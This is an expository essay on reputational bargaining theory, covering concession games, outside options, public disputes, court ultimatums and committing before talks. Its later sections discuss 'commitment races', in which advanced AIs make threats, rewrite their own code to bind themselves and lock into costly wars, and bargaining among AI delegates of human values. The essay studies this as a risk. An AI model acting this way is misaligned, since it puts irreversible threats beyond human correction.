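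Without the option, the two parties would be evenly matched in a war of attrition, and each would expect 0.3. With it, a flexible party expects 0.5 against a flexible opponent and 0.35 against a stubborn one, or almost 0.5 on average. The option raises a flexible party's payoff by nearly 0.2, even though it is worth only 0.05 more than giving in and is used in one negotiation out of 100. An option worth 0.29 would change nothing, because a flexible party would rather accept 0.3 than leave. With the 0.35 option, a real commitment type gets about 0.35, well below what a flexible party gets, whereas in the war of attrition the two do almost equally well.

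Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when the outside option becomes available only later, or when only one party has it. But their commitment types all demand so much that the opponent would rather leave. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 8*, asks what would happen with a richer set of types. In the example, a type that demands 0.6 leaves its opponent 0.4, more than the 0.35 the opponent would get by leaving, so a party could gain by imitating that type. On this reasoning, an outside option limits how much a party can gain by seeming stubborn but need not remove the gain.

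*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture*, by Jack Fanning, studies such a set of types. A seller names a price, and the buyer can accept it, leave or name a lower one. For nearly every price, some commitment type insists on it, and flexible parties always imitate one of these types. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer values the item at $100. If the buyer has an outside option worth $35, they trade at about $50 when commitment types are rare. If the option is worth $60, the price falls to about $40, just low enough to keep the buyer from leaving. Parties known to be flexible would reach the same prices by alternating offers. Fanning gets this result because imitating a moderate type works better than imitating a greedy one, whereas Compte and Jehiel get it because nobody imitates.

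Fanning's results differ more from earlier work when the buyer's outside option is private information. Suppose the item is worth $100 to every buyer, but their outside options are spread evenly from almost nothing to almost $100. Under the Coase conjecture, all buyers could hold out for a price close to zero, which is the most that the buyer with the best outside option would accept. Fanning finds that the seller can charge about $50. Buyers whose outside option is worth less than $50 accept immediately, and the others leave.

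The $50 figure comes from the race to build a reputation, which favors the party that leaves more for the other. If the seller asks $50, that leaves the buyer $50, and any lower counter-offer would leave the seller less than that. The buyer would lose the race, so the buyer must accept or leave at once. If the seller asks $60, that leaves the buyer only $40. A buyer who counters with $45 is then the more generous party, and the seller gives in.

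There is almost no delay, as Coase predicted, but half the buyers leave even though each would gain from trading at a low enough price. The parties lose a quarter of the total gains from trade. Fanning also describes a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which a party that leaves must search a market for another partner, who may be stubborn too. In that model, inefficient delay persists even when commitment is extremely rare. An outside option protects a party from a stubborn opponent but does not guarantee a good agreement.

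### One reputation and two opponents

A government that owes several groups of creditors has a different problem, because each group can see how it treats the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central party, C, that negotiates with A over one surplus and with B over another. All three demand the same share and are equally patient, and everyone sees every concession. C is either stubborn in both disputes or flexible in both.

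If C gives in to A, B learns that C is flexible. Since B may still be stubborn, C is now on the losing side of Myerson's one-sided case and immediately gives in to B as well. C therefore cannot give in to only one opponent, and can choose only how long to hold out before giving in to both.

This matters for the payoffs only if one of C's opponents has the highest reputation of the three. Suppose each surplus is worth 1, and everyone demands 0.6 and discounts at 5 percent a week. A's reputation is 0.16, C's is 0.02 and B's is 0.01. In separate negotiations, C would be weaker than A and would expect 0.40 against A. C would be stronger than B, who would concede at the start with probability one half, so C would expect 0.50 against B.

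When the two disputes take place in public, A begins by waiting while B and C fight. A benefits from waiting because, if B gives in, C will face A alone with a lower reputation than A's and may have to concede immediately.

C's position in that fight is worse than in a separate dispute with B. Holding out for a week delays two shares of 0.4, so C loses about 0.04 instead of 0.02, but it still gains only 0.2 if B gives in. B has to concede at a rate of 20 percent a week instead of 10 percent to keep C willing to wait, so B's reputation grows at 20 percent a week while C's grows at 10 percent.

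A starts to concede once the other two have caught up with its reputation of 0.16. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that B and C must reach that level at the same time. B needs about 14 weeks, but C would need about 21. C therefore has to concede to both opponents at the start with probability one half. If C does not concede then, its reputation jumps to 0.04, from which it also reaches 0.16 in about 14 weeks.

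| Party | Initial reputation | Expected payoff, separate disputes | Expected payoff, public disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.575 | 0.537 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

C loses its whole advantage over B and expects no more than it would get by giving in to both opponents immediately. B has the lowest reputation, but it gains because C's dispute with A weakens C. A does worse because C concedes to it at the start with probability 0.5, compared with 0.875 in a separate dispute.

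B does even better if C has more at stake with A. Suppose C shares three times as much surplus with A as with B. B then has to concede four times as fast as in a separate dispute to keep C waiting, and its reputation grows four times as fast. C concedes at the start with probability 0.75, and B expects 0.55. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this is why small creditors who refuse to settle can get very good terms from a government whose main negotiation is with someone else.

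C does not always lose. If its reputation were the lowest of the three, it would expect only 0.4 from each opponent even in separate disputes, so it would have no advantage to lose. B would still gain and A would still lose. If C's reputation were at least as high as both opponents', all three would expect the same as in separate disputes.

C's loss remains even as stubbornness becomes rare, because the probability that C concedes at the start depends only on the ratios between the three reputations. If all three were 1,000 times smaller, the disputes could last much longer, but C would still concede at the start with probability one half and lose 0.1. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that when the stakes are equal and the ratios are fixed, with C's reputation between the other two, C's loss always approaches a positive limit as the reputations approach zero.

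This proof relies on everyone making the same demand and being equally patient. In the two-party game, the ratio of reputations still matters as reputations shrink toward zero only when the parties are tied in this way, since even a small difference in demands or patience would eventually outweigh it. But that happens so slowly that the fixed-ratio result may still describe disputes in which stubbornness is uncommon but not extremely rare. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also do not let the parties choose their demands. If C could choose, it might recover some of its loss by asking for less.

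Changing what the parties can see, or when they negotiate, does not solve C's problem. Suppose B learns that A and C have settled but not which of them gave in. Because it may have been C, B becomes less convinced that C is stubborn, and C may have to concede to B at once. C then does worse than in separate disputes, and both of its opponents do better, even if all three start with the same reputation. C can also lose when reputations start equal if it negotiates with A before B. The prospect of the second dispute makes A concede faster in the first, so A's reputation grows faster than C's, and C may have to concede at the start to keep up.

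### When a party can call for a ruling

So far, holding out has always raised a party's reputation. It may not if a party with a good case would do more than hold out, such as go to court. In *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2024) call a commitment type "justified" because evidence supports its demand. Party 1 can issue an ultimatum that party 2 must accept or contest before a judge. A justified party 1 issues one at its first opportunity, which arrives at random, for instance when it finds a lawyer or obtains the documents it needs. A flexible party 1 has no evidence, but can bluff by issuing an ultimatum at any time.

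Suppose two parties are dividing a total of 1, and each demands 0.6. Party 1 pays 0.06 to issue an ultimatum, and party 2 pays 0.05 to contest it in court. The judge finds out whether each claim is justified and rules against a bluffer. Party 2 gets 0.4 if it accepts the ultimatum. If it contests, it gets 0.6 if it exposes a bluff and 0.4 if it loses, minus the 0.05 cost in either case.

How often flexible parties bluff depends on party 2's costs. Contesting costs 0.05 and gains 0.2 if the ultimatum is a bluff, so party 2 is indifferent between contesting and accepting when one ultimatum in four is a bluff. With fewer bluffs, party 2 would always accept, and every flexible party 1 would want to bluff. With more, a flexible party 2 would always contest, and bluffing would lose money. In equilibrium, therefore, a quarter of all ultimatums are bluffs.

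A bluffer gives up 0.06 to make an ultimatum and gains 0.2 if party 2 accepts, so bluffing breaks even when party 2 accepts 30 percent of ultimatums. A justified party 2 never accepts one, so once party 2's reputation passes 0.7, fewer than 30 percent could succeed even if every flexible party 2 accepted. Flexible parties then stop bluffing.

A flexible party 1 gains nothing on net from bluffing, because it is indifferent between bluffing and conceding. The option to bluff matters because of what party 2 infers when no ultimatum comes. When party 1's reputation is low, flexible parties far outnumber justified ones but issue only a third as many ultimatums in total. A justified party is therefore much more likely than a flexible one to issue an ultimatum in any given week, so each week without one suggests to party 2 that party 1 has no case.

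Both parties still concede at the same rates as in the basic concession game. At a discount rate of 5 percent a week, party 1's reputation would grow at 10 percent a week without the court. If a justified party 1 gets chances to issue an ultimatum at a rate of 4 percent a week, its reputation grows at only about 6 percent a week while it is small. The reputation of party 2, which cannot issue ultimatums, still grows at 10 percent a week.

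This can make a strong party weak. Consider the version of Example A in which party 1's reputation is 0.001 and party 2's is 0.0001. Without the court, party 2 concedes immediately with probability 0.9, and party 1's expected payoff is 0.58. With the court, party 1 concedes immediately with probability 0.54 and its expected payoff falls to 0.40, while party 2's rises from 0.40 to 0.51. With the original reputations of 0.1 and 0.01, the race is shorter, and party 1's expected payoff falls only from 0.58 to 0.56.

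The option of threatening court can help a flexible party 1, but only if others already think it is probably justified. When party 1's reputation is above 0.75 and it is still willing to bluff, a flexible party issues ultimatums more often than a justified one, so a week without an ultimatum makes party 1 look more justified. That never happens in this example, because party 2's reputation passes 0.7 first and party 1 stops bluffing. If issuing an ultimatum cost 0.02 and contesting one cost 0.10, the two thresholds would be 0.5 for party 1 and 0.9 for party 2. Party 1 would then gain from the option if opportunities to use it were very frequent, its own reputation started between 0.5 and 0.9, and party 2's started below 0.9.

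In the limit as commitment becomes rare on both sides, the court's costs and its treatment of two flexible parties no longer affect the division. If commitment types exist for nearly every demand, the division depends only on the discount rates and how often opportunities arrive. Party 1 gets its usual share, r₂/(r₁ + r₂), if opportunities arrive more slowly than its discount rate, r₁. If they arrive faster, their arrival rate replaces r₁ in the formula. For example, when both parties discount at 5 percent a week and opportunities arrive at 4 percent a week, party 1 gets half. When opportunities arrive at 20 percent a week, it gets 0.05/(0.20 + 0.05), or one fifth.

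Some American states, including California, Illinois and Texas, forbid lawyers to threaten criminal or disciplinary action in settlement talks, mainly because such threats seem to give the aggressor an unfair advantage. Ekmekci and Zhang point out that this reasoning leaves out how a failure to threaten can look like weakness. A ban may therefore help the people it is meant to restrain, if their opponents would otherwise expect anyone with a real case to make a threat.

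The problem can remain even when both sides can go to court. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, finds that if both sides get opportunities to issue an ultimatum often enough, there can be equilibria in which neither side's reputation grows to certainty. Holding out raises a party's reputation, but not issuing an ultimatum lowers it. There is then no date by which every flexible party has conceded, and costly delay can persist even when justified parties are very rare.

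### Deadlines, mediators and public information

When a deadline is uncertain, bargainers still have an incentive to imitate commitment types, but being more patient may no longer give them an advantage. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* shows this for commitment types that are very rare and make fixed demands. If those types can change their demands over time, the division approaches the one that alternating offers would produce. Fanning (2016), in *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”*, extends the results to a known deadline when agreements take an unpredictable time to carry out. For example, two sports teams may agree on a player's transfer before a midnight deadline but fail to finish the paperwork in time.

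Mediators can make it less attractive to pretend to be stubborn. *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021) introduces a mediator who must sometimes stay silent about an accepted deal. *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023) works out the best timing. The mediator asks both sides immediately whether they are flexible, but waits before suggesting an agreement. She settles disputes between two flexible parties early and initially holds back any agreement that involves a stubborn one, so a flexible party that pretends to be stubborn gives up its chance of an early settlement.

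Disputes do not necessarily get shorter when outsiders investigate the parties and publish what they learn. Basak (2024), in *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, finds that information about the weaker party does not change the parties' total payoff, and information about the stronger party reduces it, unless the information can change which of them is stronger.

Example A shows why. Party 1 has a reputation of 0.1 and expects 0.58, while party 2 has a reputation of 0.01 and expects 0.40. Suppose a report about party 2 is equally likely to lower its reputation to zero or raise it to 0.02. Party 1 then expects 0.60 or 0.56, which still averages 0.58. If the report is instead about party 1, and is equally likely to lower its reputation to 0.05 or raise it to 0.15, party 1 expects 0.56 or about 0.587. It loses more from the bad report than it gains from the good one, so its average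 falls to about 0.57, while party 2 still expects 0.40.

A report that might prove party 1 flexible has a different effect. If the report is equally likely to lower party 1's reputation to zero or raise it to 0.2, one side will almost certainly concede immediately either way. The total payoff rises slightly, but party 1's expected payoff falls below 0.5. A party whose strength depends on doubt about whether it is flexible therefore has good reason to oppose an investigation that could settle the question, even when the investigation would reduce what the parties lose to delay.

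### What the two-party advantage needs

A small reputation can win party 1 a share of 0.7 only if party 2 has no alternative worth more than 0.3. Otherwise, party 2 will leave when it hears the demand. Party 2 must also be the weaker side, given both parties' reputations, patience and demands. If party 1 is negotiating with others who can see what it does, none of them should have a higher reputation than party 1. And a party that really could not accept less than 0.7 must have no easy way to prove it. If it did, party 2 would wonder why party 1 had not done so.

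A party with a reputation for stubbornness gets the full advantage when these conditions hold, but it can still have an advantage when one of them fails. An opponent with an alternative worth 0.35 may still give in to a demand of 0.6, and a party with a large enough reputation may gain from the threat of a ruling. The advantage is most vulnerable when the opponent starts with only a small doubt about whether the party will ever give in. Small doubts take longest to grow, so a slightly slower rate of growth can decide who concedes.

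## Choosing to become stubborn before bargaining starts

In the models so far, a party cannot choose whether to be a commitment type. A flexible party can only choose whether to act like one. But a union leader can decide before wage talks whether to promise the members a minimum, and a company can decide whom to send to the table. A party preparing for a negotiation can do three different things:

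- It can plan to imitate a commitment type while staying free to concede.
- It can raise the chance that it will be unable to concede. A leader does this by making a promise that the members may or may not enforce.
- It can make certain that it will never concede.

A bargainer who only imitates stubbornness gives up nothing and starts with the same reputation as before. A promise that may or may not bind the bargainer raises that initial reputation if the other side knows about it, even though they can't tell whether it has bound. Full commitment affects the other side's behavior only if they find out about it, so Schelling's house buyer needs the seller to see his bet.

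### Raising the chance of being committed

Suppose two equally patient parties both demand 0.6 and both have a reputation of 0.01. Each expects 0.4, as in Example C. Party 1 now makes a public promise that doubles its chance of being unable to concede to 0.02. Party 2 is now the weaker side and must concede at the start with probability 1 − 0.01/0.02, or one half. A flexible party 1 therefore expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5, while party 2 still expects 0.4.

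Party 1 has gained 0.1 by raising its chance of being unable to yield by one percentage point. Each further increase of the same size adds less. If party 1's reputation is k times party 2's, a flexible party 1 expects 0.6 − 0.2/k, so going from k = 1 to k = 2 brings 0.1, half of the 0.2 it could gain at most.

If party 2 also doubles its chance of being stubborn, both parties' payoffs are 0.4 again. Their total payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.8, because party 1 loses its advantage and party 2 gains nothing. The chance of permanent deadlock is now 4 in 10,000, four times what it was when neither party had doubled its chance. To gain, party 2 has to overtake party 1, for example by raising its chance to 0.04, and party 1 then has the same reason to overtake party 2.

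As both chances rise, it becomes more costly to be one of the parties that really can't concede. Someone who has come to regard any share below 0.6 as worthless may not mind a deadlock, so we should measure this cost by the values the party held before. When both reputations are z, a truly committed party expects

0.4(1 − z^1.5).

If its opponent were sure to concede eventually, and conceded at a rate equal to twice the discount rate, the committed party would expect two thirds of 0.6, or 0.4. But a fraction z of opponents never concede, and by the time all the flexible ones have conceded, delay has reduced the value of an agreement to √z of what it was. This lowers the committed party's expected payoff from 0.4 by a fraction z × √z, or z^1.5.

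| Chance that each party is committed | A flexible party expects | A committed party expects | Chance of permanent deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.04% |
| 25% | 0.400 | 0.350 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.259 | 25% |

This cost eventually stops the race. Suppose each party can choose any chance of commitment for free, and cares about its average payoff across the cases in which it ends up flexible and those in which it ends up committed. If party 1 is ahead, this average is

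0.6 − 0.2z₂/z₁ − 0.4z₂z₁^1.5,

which is highest when z₁ is about 0.64. But if party 2 has already raised its own chance above about 0.39, even the best choice brings party 1 less than the 0.4 it can get by staying flexible. Party 1 then does better to drop out of the race. Whoever first becomes quite likely to be stubborn wins, so each party has a reason to hurry.

The size of the demand matters too, because a larger demand needs a larger reputation to support it, as in Example B. Sanktjohanser combines the chance of commitment, z, and the demand, a, in a single measure of strength, z^(1/(1 − a)). The exponent is 2.5 for a demand of 0.6 and 5 for a demand of 0.8. If party 1 doubled its chance of commitment to 0.02 but also raised its demand to 0.8, it would become the weaker side and still expect only 0.4. With the same demand and a chance of 0.2, it would expect 0.7.

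Making retreat more damaging to yourself has a different effect from raising the chance that you can't retreat at all. Political scientists call the damage a leader suffers at home for backing down an audience cost. Sanktjohanser reports a result by Ozyurt on international disputes in which either side may wait, back down or attack, with a small chance that a side is committed to waiting. Higher audience costs help a leader only if that leader is already the stronger side, whereas a higher chance of commitment helps a party that starts level with its opponent.

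### Commitment that nobody sees

Suppose party 1 can bind itself without party 2 noticing. Party 2 then keeps conceding at the same rate as before. A flexible party 1 could do everything a bound one does, including hold out forever, but it could also give in. Secret commitment therefore never gets party 1 more than flexibility would, and it gets less whenever party 2 turns out to be immovable. If party 2 understands this, it has no reason to suspect that party 1 has secretly bound itself, unless staying flexible has some other disadvantage.

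In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) subtract something from flexible players' payoffs because their behavior is more sophisticated, and assume that more successful kinds of player become more common over time. However small the deduction, a population is stable only if it includes some commitment types. If everyone else were flexible, a player who always made the usual demand without thinking would get the same agreements and avoid the deduction.

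In the example with demands of 0.6, a committed player expects 0.4z^1.5 less than a flexible one, so if being flexible lowers a player's payoff by c, the two do equally well when 0.4z^1.5 = c. This keeps 1 percent of players committed when c is 0.0004 of the surplus, and about 1 in 5,400 when c is one millionth. If there are fewer committed players than this, they do better than flexible ones and spread, and if there are more, they do worse.

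This is a plausible reason for the small doubts that reputational models assume, but it does not establish how much of the surplus those doubts waste. In an earlier version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001) found that stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus. Commitment types are most common when the parties waste almost none of the surplus or almost all of it.

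A party may also remain inflexible because flexibility requires an investment. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a seller who, before bargaining with a buyer, can pay for a technology that lowers production costs. Suppose the buyer values the item at 1, and making it costs the seller 0.8 with the old technology and 0.2 with the new one. A seller with the old technology can credibly refuse any price below 0.8, because they would lose money by accepting it.

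If the buyer can see which technology the seller has and they are equally patient, they split the gain from trade equally. The price is 0.9 with the old technology and 0.6 with the new one, so the seller earns 0.1 or 0.4 before paying for the technology. The seller will therefore pay at most 0.3 for a technology that saves 0.6. If it costs 0.4, the seller keeps the old one, and the two together forgo 0.2.

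Pei and Vairo show that secrecy does not solve this problem if the saving is large enough, even though a buyer who can't see the new technology can't demand a lower price because of it. If every seller adopted the technology, buyers would offer low prices, and adoption would no longer be worth its cost. In equilibrium, some sellers therefore keep their high costs, and when the buyer offers a low price, they trade only after a delay. Remaining hard to bargain with saves these sellers the cost of adoption, so the example fits the general rule about hidden commitment.

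### Commitment that others can see

Commitment is worth much more if the other side sees it before responding. Suppose each party decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to commit to a share *a* of the surplus, where *a* is more than half. Each then sees what the other decided. If neither has committed, they split the surplus evenly. If only one has committed, it gets *a* and the other gets 1 − *a*. If both have committed, both get nothing.

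Let p be the share of parties that commit. A committed party gets a whenever it meets a flexible one, so it expects (1 − p)a. A flexible party expects (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − a). These are equal when

p = 2a − 1.

If fewer parties than this commit, committing yields more than staying flexible, so more of them will choose it. The reverse holds if more commit. The proportion who commit therefore tends towards this level, at which each party expects to receive 2a(1 − a).

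| Share that committed parties insist on | Parties that commit | Each party expects | Pairs that deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.48 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.18 | 64% |

Greedier commitments are more common because they take more from flexible parties. When a is 0.9, a flexible party that meets a committed one keeps only 0.1, so it loses little if it commits instead and the two deadlock. Surplus is lost only when both parties have committed, but at a = 0.9 this happens in nearly two thirds of pairs. All parties would do better if nobody could commit.

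If one party can always commit first, it gets a, and nothing is wasted because the other party sees the commitment and accepts 1 − a. The simultaneous case is wasteful because each party has to guess what the other is doing.

Attempts to commit can also fail. For example, a leader may find that voters have forgotten the promise. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes a 1982 model by Crawford in which each party knows only its own cost of backing out of a commitment. Crawford showed that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This is surprising because one would expect weak commitments to do less harm than strong ones.

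A simplified version shows why attempts to commit are hard to avoid when they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose each party can try to commit to demanding 0.6 of the surplus, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and both parties then see which attempts succeeded. If neither did, they split the surplus evenly. Trying raises a party's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.51 if the opponent doesn't try, and from 0.490 to 0.495 if the opponent does. So both always try, although each would get 0.50 if neither did, and one negotiation in 100 ends in deadlock because both attempts succeed.

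More generally, trying to commit is always worthwhile if the chance of success is below 2a − 1, the fraction of parties that commit when commitment is certain to work. Unreliable commitment is attractive because both parties seldom end up committed at once. With demands of 0.6, the threshold is 20 percent. Above it, parties try only some of the time, just often enough that 20 percent of them end up committed.

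Miettinen's survey of such models, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), also concludes that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable, even when the parties know each other's preferences. Still, the waste may be small when commitment is weak. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both parties' power to commit goes to zero, the outcome approaches a generalized Nash bargaining solution, in which one party's gain may count for more than the other's. The loss is also small in the simplified example, at only 1 percent when attempts to commit succeed one time in ten.

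In Dutta's model, a party that backs down from its demand suffers a penalty, so a greedy demand can make the opponent stubborn. Suppose party 2 has demanded 0.5, its penalty is three times the amount it concedes, and continued disagreement is worth 0.3 to it. If party 1 demands 0.52, party 2 gets 0.48 − 0.06, or 0.42, by backing down, which is better than disagreement. If party 1 demands 0.6, party 2 would get only 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1, so it prefers to hold firm. Dutta also finds that some equilibria with delay begin with extreme demands that soften over time, a pattern the basic reputational model rules out.

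### Which bargainers survive selection

People may also be tough without having chosen it for strategic reasons. If tougher bargainers do better, toughness can spread because others copy them or because they leave more descendants. This depends largely on whether opponents can see that a bargainer is tough.

The ultimatum game gives the clearest case. One player, the proposer, offers a division, and the other, the responder, either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder committed to rejecting low offers gets better ones only if the proposer can see that commitment. Otherwise, the tough responder gets the same offers as everyone else and loses out by rejecting some of them. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that selection eliminates tough responders in this game unless proposers directly observe their commitment. But tough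 behavior survives in a two-stage game where both players make demands, and the players can waste almost the whole surplus.

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, start from experiments in which people overvalue what they own or judge what is fair in their own favor. A bargainer with such a bias may earn more if the opponent can see it and adjusts to it. Heifetz and Segev identify a class of bargaining procedures under which the population ends up moderately tough.

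A small example suggests why moderation might win. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1. A party with toughness t treats the first t it receives as worth nothing. In any agreement, each party first receives its own t, and the two split the rest equally. If neither is tough, each gets 0.25 on average. A single party with t = 1/3 averages 0.33 against an ordinary opponent, because its better terms outweigh the loss of every deal worth less than 1/3. If each party becomes tougher whenever that raises its own average, they settle at t = 1/4. They then reach no agreement when the surplus is below one half, and each averages only 0.19.

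In international relations, *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds the same trade-off. Irrationally tough states get better bargains but also have more wasteful conflicts. The model above differs in that commitment is all-or-nothing, and only the risk of meeting another committed party limits a committed party's greed.

People who insist on exactly half may protect others from greedier bargainers. Suppose some of a population insists on half and the rest are flexible. A newcomer who commits to 0.9 gets that share from flexible people but nothing from those who insist on half. If more than 4/9 of the population insists on half, the newcomer expects less than 0.5 and would do better to be moderate. If the newcomer commits to 0.6 instead, the threshold falls to 1/6.

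But this protection can weaken. When greedy bargainers appear, a flexible person still gets 0.1 from them, while someone who insists on half gets nothing. Flexible people therefore do slightly better, and if they become common enough, greed becomes advantageous again. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) examines how such responsive strategies can destabilize an equal division.

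### Commitment races

If a visible commitment wins a larger share unless the other party has made a conflicting one, each party wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could be dangerous for advanced AIs. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and so ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, even if the other side created the threat to exploit the agent. It also makes threats when it expects others to give in.

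In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same time, they crash. Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing first if the other learns of its commitment before fixing its own, even if it didn't commit earlier in time. Agents that can work out each other's reasoning may learn of each other's commitments without meeting.

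*The Commitment Races problem* includes an example in which neither side is trying to be greedy. Two AIs each decide early to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

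The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose two parties can divide gains that add up to 1, but party 2 has no use for more than 0.5. The Nash solution gives each of them 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could get, which is 1 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2, so party 1 gets 2/3 and party 2 gets 1/3. If party 1 insists on 2/3 and party 2 on 1/2, each is asking only for its fair share under its own rule, but the demands add up to 7/6.

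One objection is that AIs clever enough to cause such a disaster would foresee it and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents in the race gain by committing early, before they have thought it through. Two agents would both benefit from first learning more about each other, but each fears that the other will commit while they do.

Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could commit itself by changing its own code, which no human can do, and that an AI might be easier to believe and harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is large, and he described his post as making strong claims that he held weakly. The visible-commitment model supports his worry about collisions only if AIs can bind themselves before they learn about each other.

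No one seems to have found a generally accepted solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. This left a narrower hope that if both sides commit and their demands overlap only slightly, they can keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

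### Accepting a greedy demand only some of the time

Another reply to greedy commitments is to accept them just rarely enough that they earn less than a fair offer would. Suppose the parties are dividing 10 units, and party 1 commits to keeping 9. Always accepting would give party 2 only 1 unit and reward the commitment, while always refusing would leave both with nothing. But party 2 can accept with a probability just under 5/9. Party 1 then expects slightly less than 9 × 5/9, or 5, so it would have done better to propose an even split.

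If party 1 demands a share a of a surplus of 1, party 2 has to accept with a probability just under 1/(2a). Party 2 therefore accepts smaller demands more often, and accepts a demand for 0.6 almost five times out of six. This policy is also less destructive than outright refusal when the parties sincerely disagree about what is fair. In the example with the two solutions, if party 2 thinks half is fair and party 1 insists on 2/3, party 2 can accept almost three times out of four, so most such encounters end in agreement.

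The main objection to this policy is that it is itself a commitment. Once party 1 has irrevocably demanded 9, party 2 would get 1 by accepting but expects only about 0.56 under the policy. Party 2 has a reason to refuse only if party 1 would have foreseen the refusal and asked for less. Each party wants the other to see its plan and give way, which would mean party 1 lowering its demand or party 2 abandoning the policy. If both have already fixed their plans, party 1 expects almost 5, party 2 expects about 0.56, and the remaining 4.4 units are lost on average.

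Defenders of the policy say that party 2 can ignore the order in which it learned things and respond to every greedy demand in the same way. But party 1 can likewise make its demand whatever party 2 plans to do. The race then starts earlier, over policies for responding to demands rather than over the demands themselves. The policy may still favor moderation if most potential victims follow it and greedy parties know this.

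The policy is better for party 2 than always accepting if it prevents more than a tenth of the demands for 0.9 that party 2 would otherwise face. Each demand prevented raises party 2's share from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Each demand not prevented lowers party 2's share by about 0.044 on average, because party 2 refuses the 0.1 with probability 4/9. For demands of a general size a, the policy has to prevent more than a fraction 1 − a of them. With a = 0.6 this is 40 percent, so the case for the policy is strongest against the largest demands.

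The commitment types that Abreu and Gul assume would make their demands even if they expected party 2 to refuse, so refusing doesn't deter them. Party 2 might therefore want to always accept their demands, but if it can't tell real commitment types from imitators, flexible parties will pose as commitment types to get the same treatment. To deter imitators, party 2 has to refuse real commitment types just as often and bear the loss.

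## Whether the model's conditions hold when idealized values are bargained over

Suppose an AI builds a delegate for each group's idealized values, lets the delegates negotiate, and adopts whatever they agree on as its objective. If the AI can examine people's motives, it might be able to tell real commitment types from imitators, which an ordinary negotiator can't do. Economists proved their theorems about reputational bargaining for much simpler disputes, so applying them here is an inference whose strength depends on which of the model's conditions still hold.

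Two conditions seem easy to meet. Delegates in a simulation could exchange offers so quickly that an agreement loses almost no value between one offer and the next, which is all the theorems require. Agreements might also be fully binding. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay on how people with different values might share the future, predicts that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible.

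### What there is to divide

A commitment type can win a large share only if the others would lose a lot without an agreement. Forethought thinks the gains from compromise could be enormous. In one of its examples, most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other galaxy within reach, each gets nearly the best future it can imagine.

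The gains are much smaller when each group always wants more resources and has its own use for them. Forethought compares this to two people who both care about worship but worship different gods. No single activity serves both, so sharing resources achieves little more than letting each person keep their own.

Whether a holdout has any power over such groups depends on the disagreement point, which is what each group gets if talks fail. Refusing to settle does the others little harm if each group keeps its own resources, but if nobody gets anything, everyone could lose the whole future they were bargaining over.

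The designers could therefore weaken holdouts by choosing what happens after a failure. For example, the AI could draw one delegate at random and follow its values alone. If two delegates value resources in proportion to the share they get, each expects half from the draw. A flexible delegate would then refuse an opponent committed to demanding 0.8, because agreeing would leave it only 0.2. The draw works like the outside options that Compte and Jehiel studied. An uncompromising group could still hold out for most of what a compromise adds beyond the draw.

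### When delay costs almost nothing

The parties to a strike lose money every week, but the parties to a simulated negotiation may lose almost nothing by prolonging it. This difference need not change what the parties expect to get. In Example A, both parties discount at 5 percent a week, the contest can last 23 weeks, and the parties expect 0.58 and 0.40. If both discount rates were a million times lower, both concession rates would be too, and the contest could last about 440,000 years. But an agreement at the very end would lose no more of its value than one in week 23 does in Example A. The chance that party 2 concedes at the start would also stay the same, because it depends only on the reputations and the ratio of the concession rates. The parties would therefore still expect 0.58 and 0.40.

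When both discount rates are exactly zero, the model makes no prediction. A flexible party loses nothing by conceding later than planned, and it gains if the other side concedes in the meantime, so each party would rather plan to concede after the other. But neither wants to wait forever, because a party that never concedes gets nothing if the other side is a commitment type. No pair of plans is therefore best for both parties. Rubinstein's formula, r₂/(r₁ + r₂), is also undefined, because it becomes 0/0.

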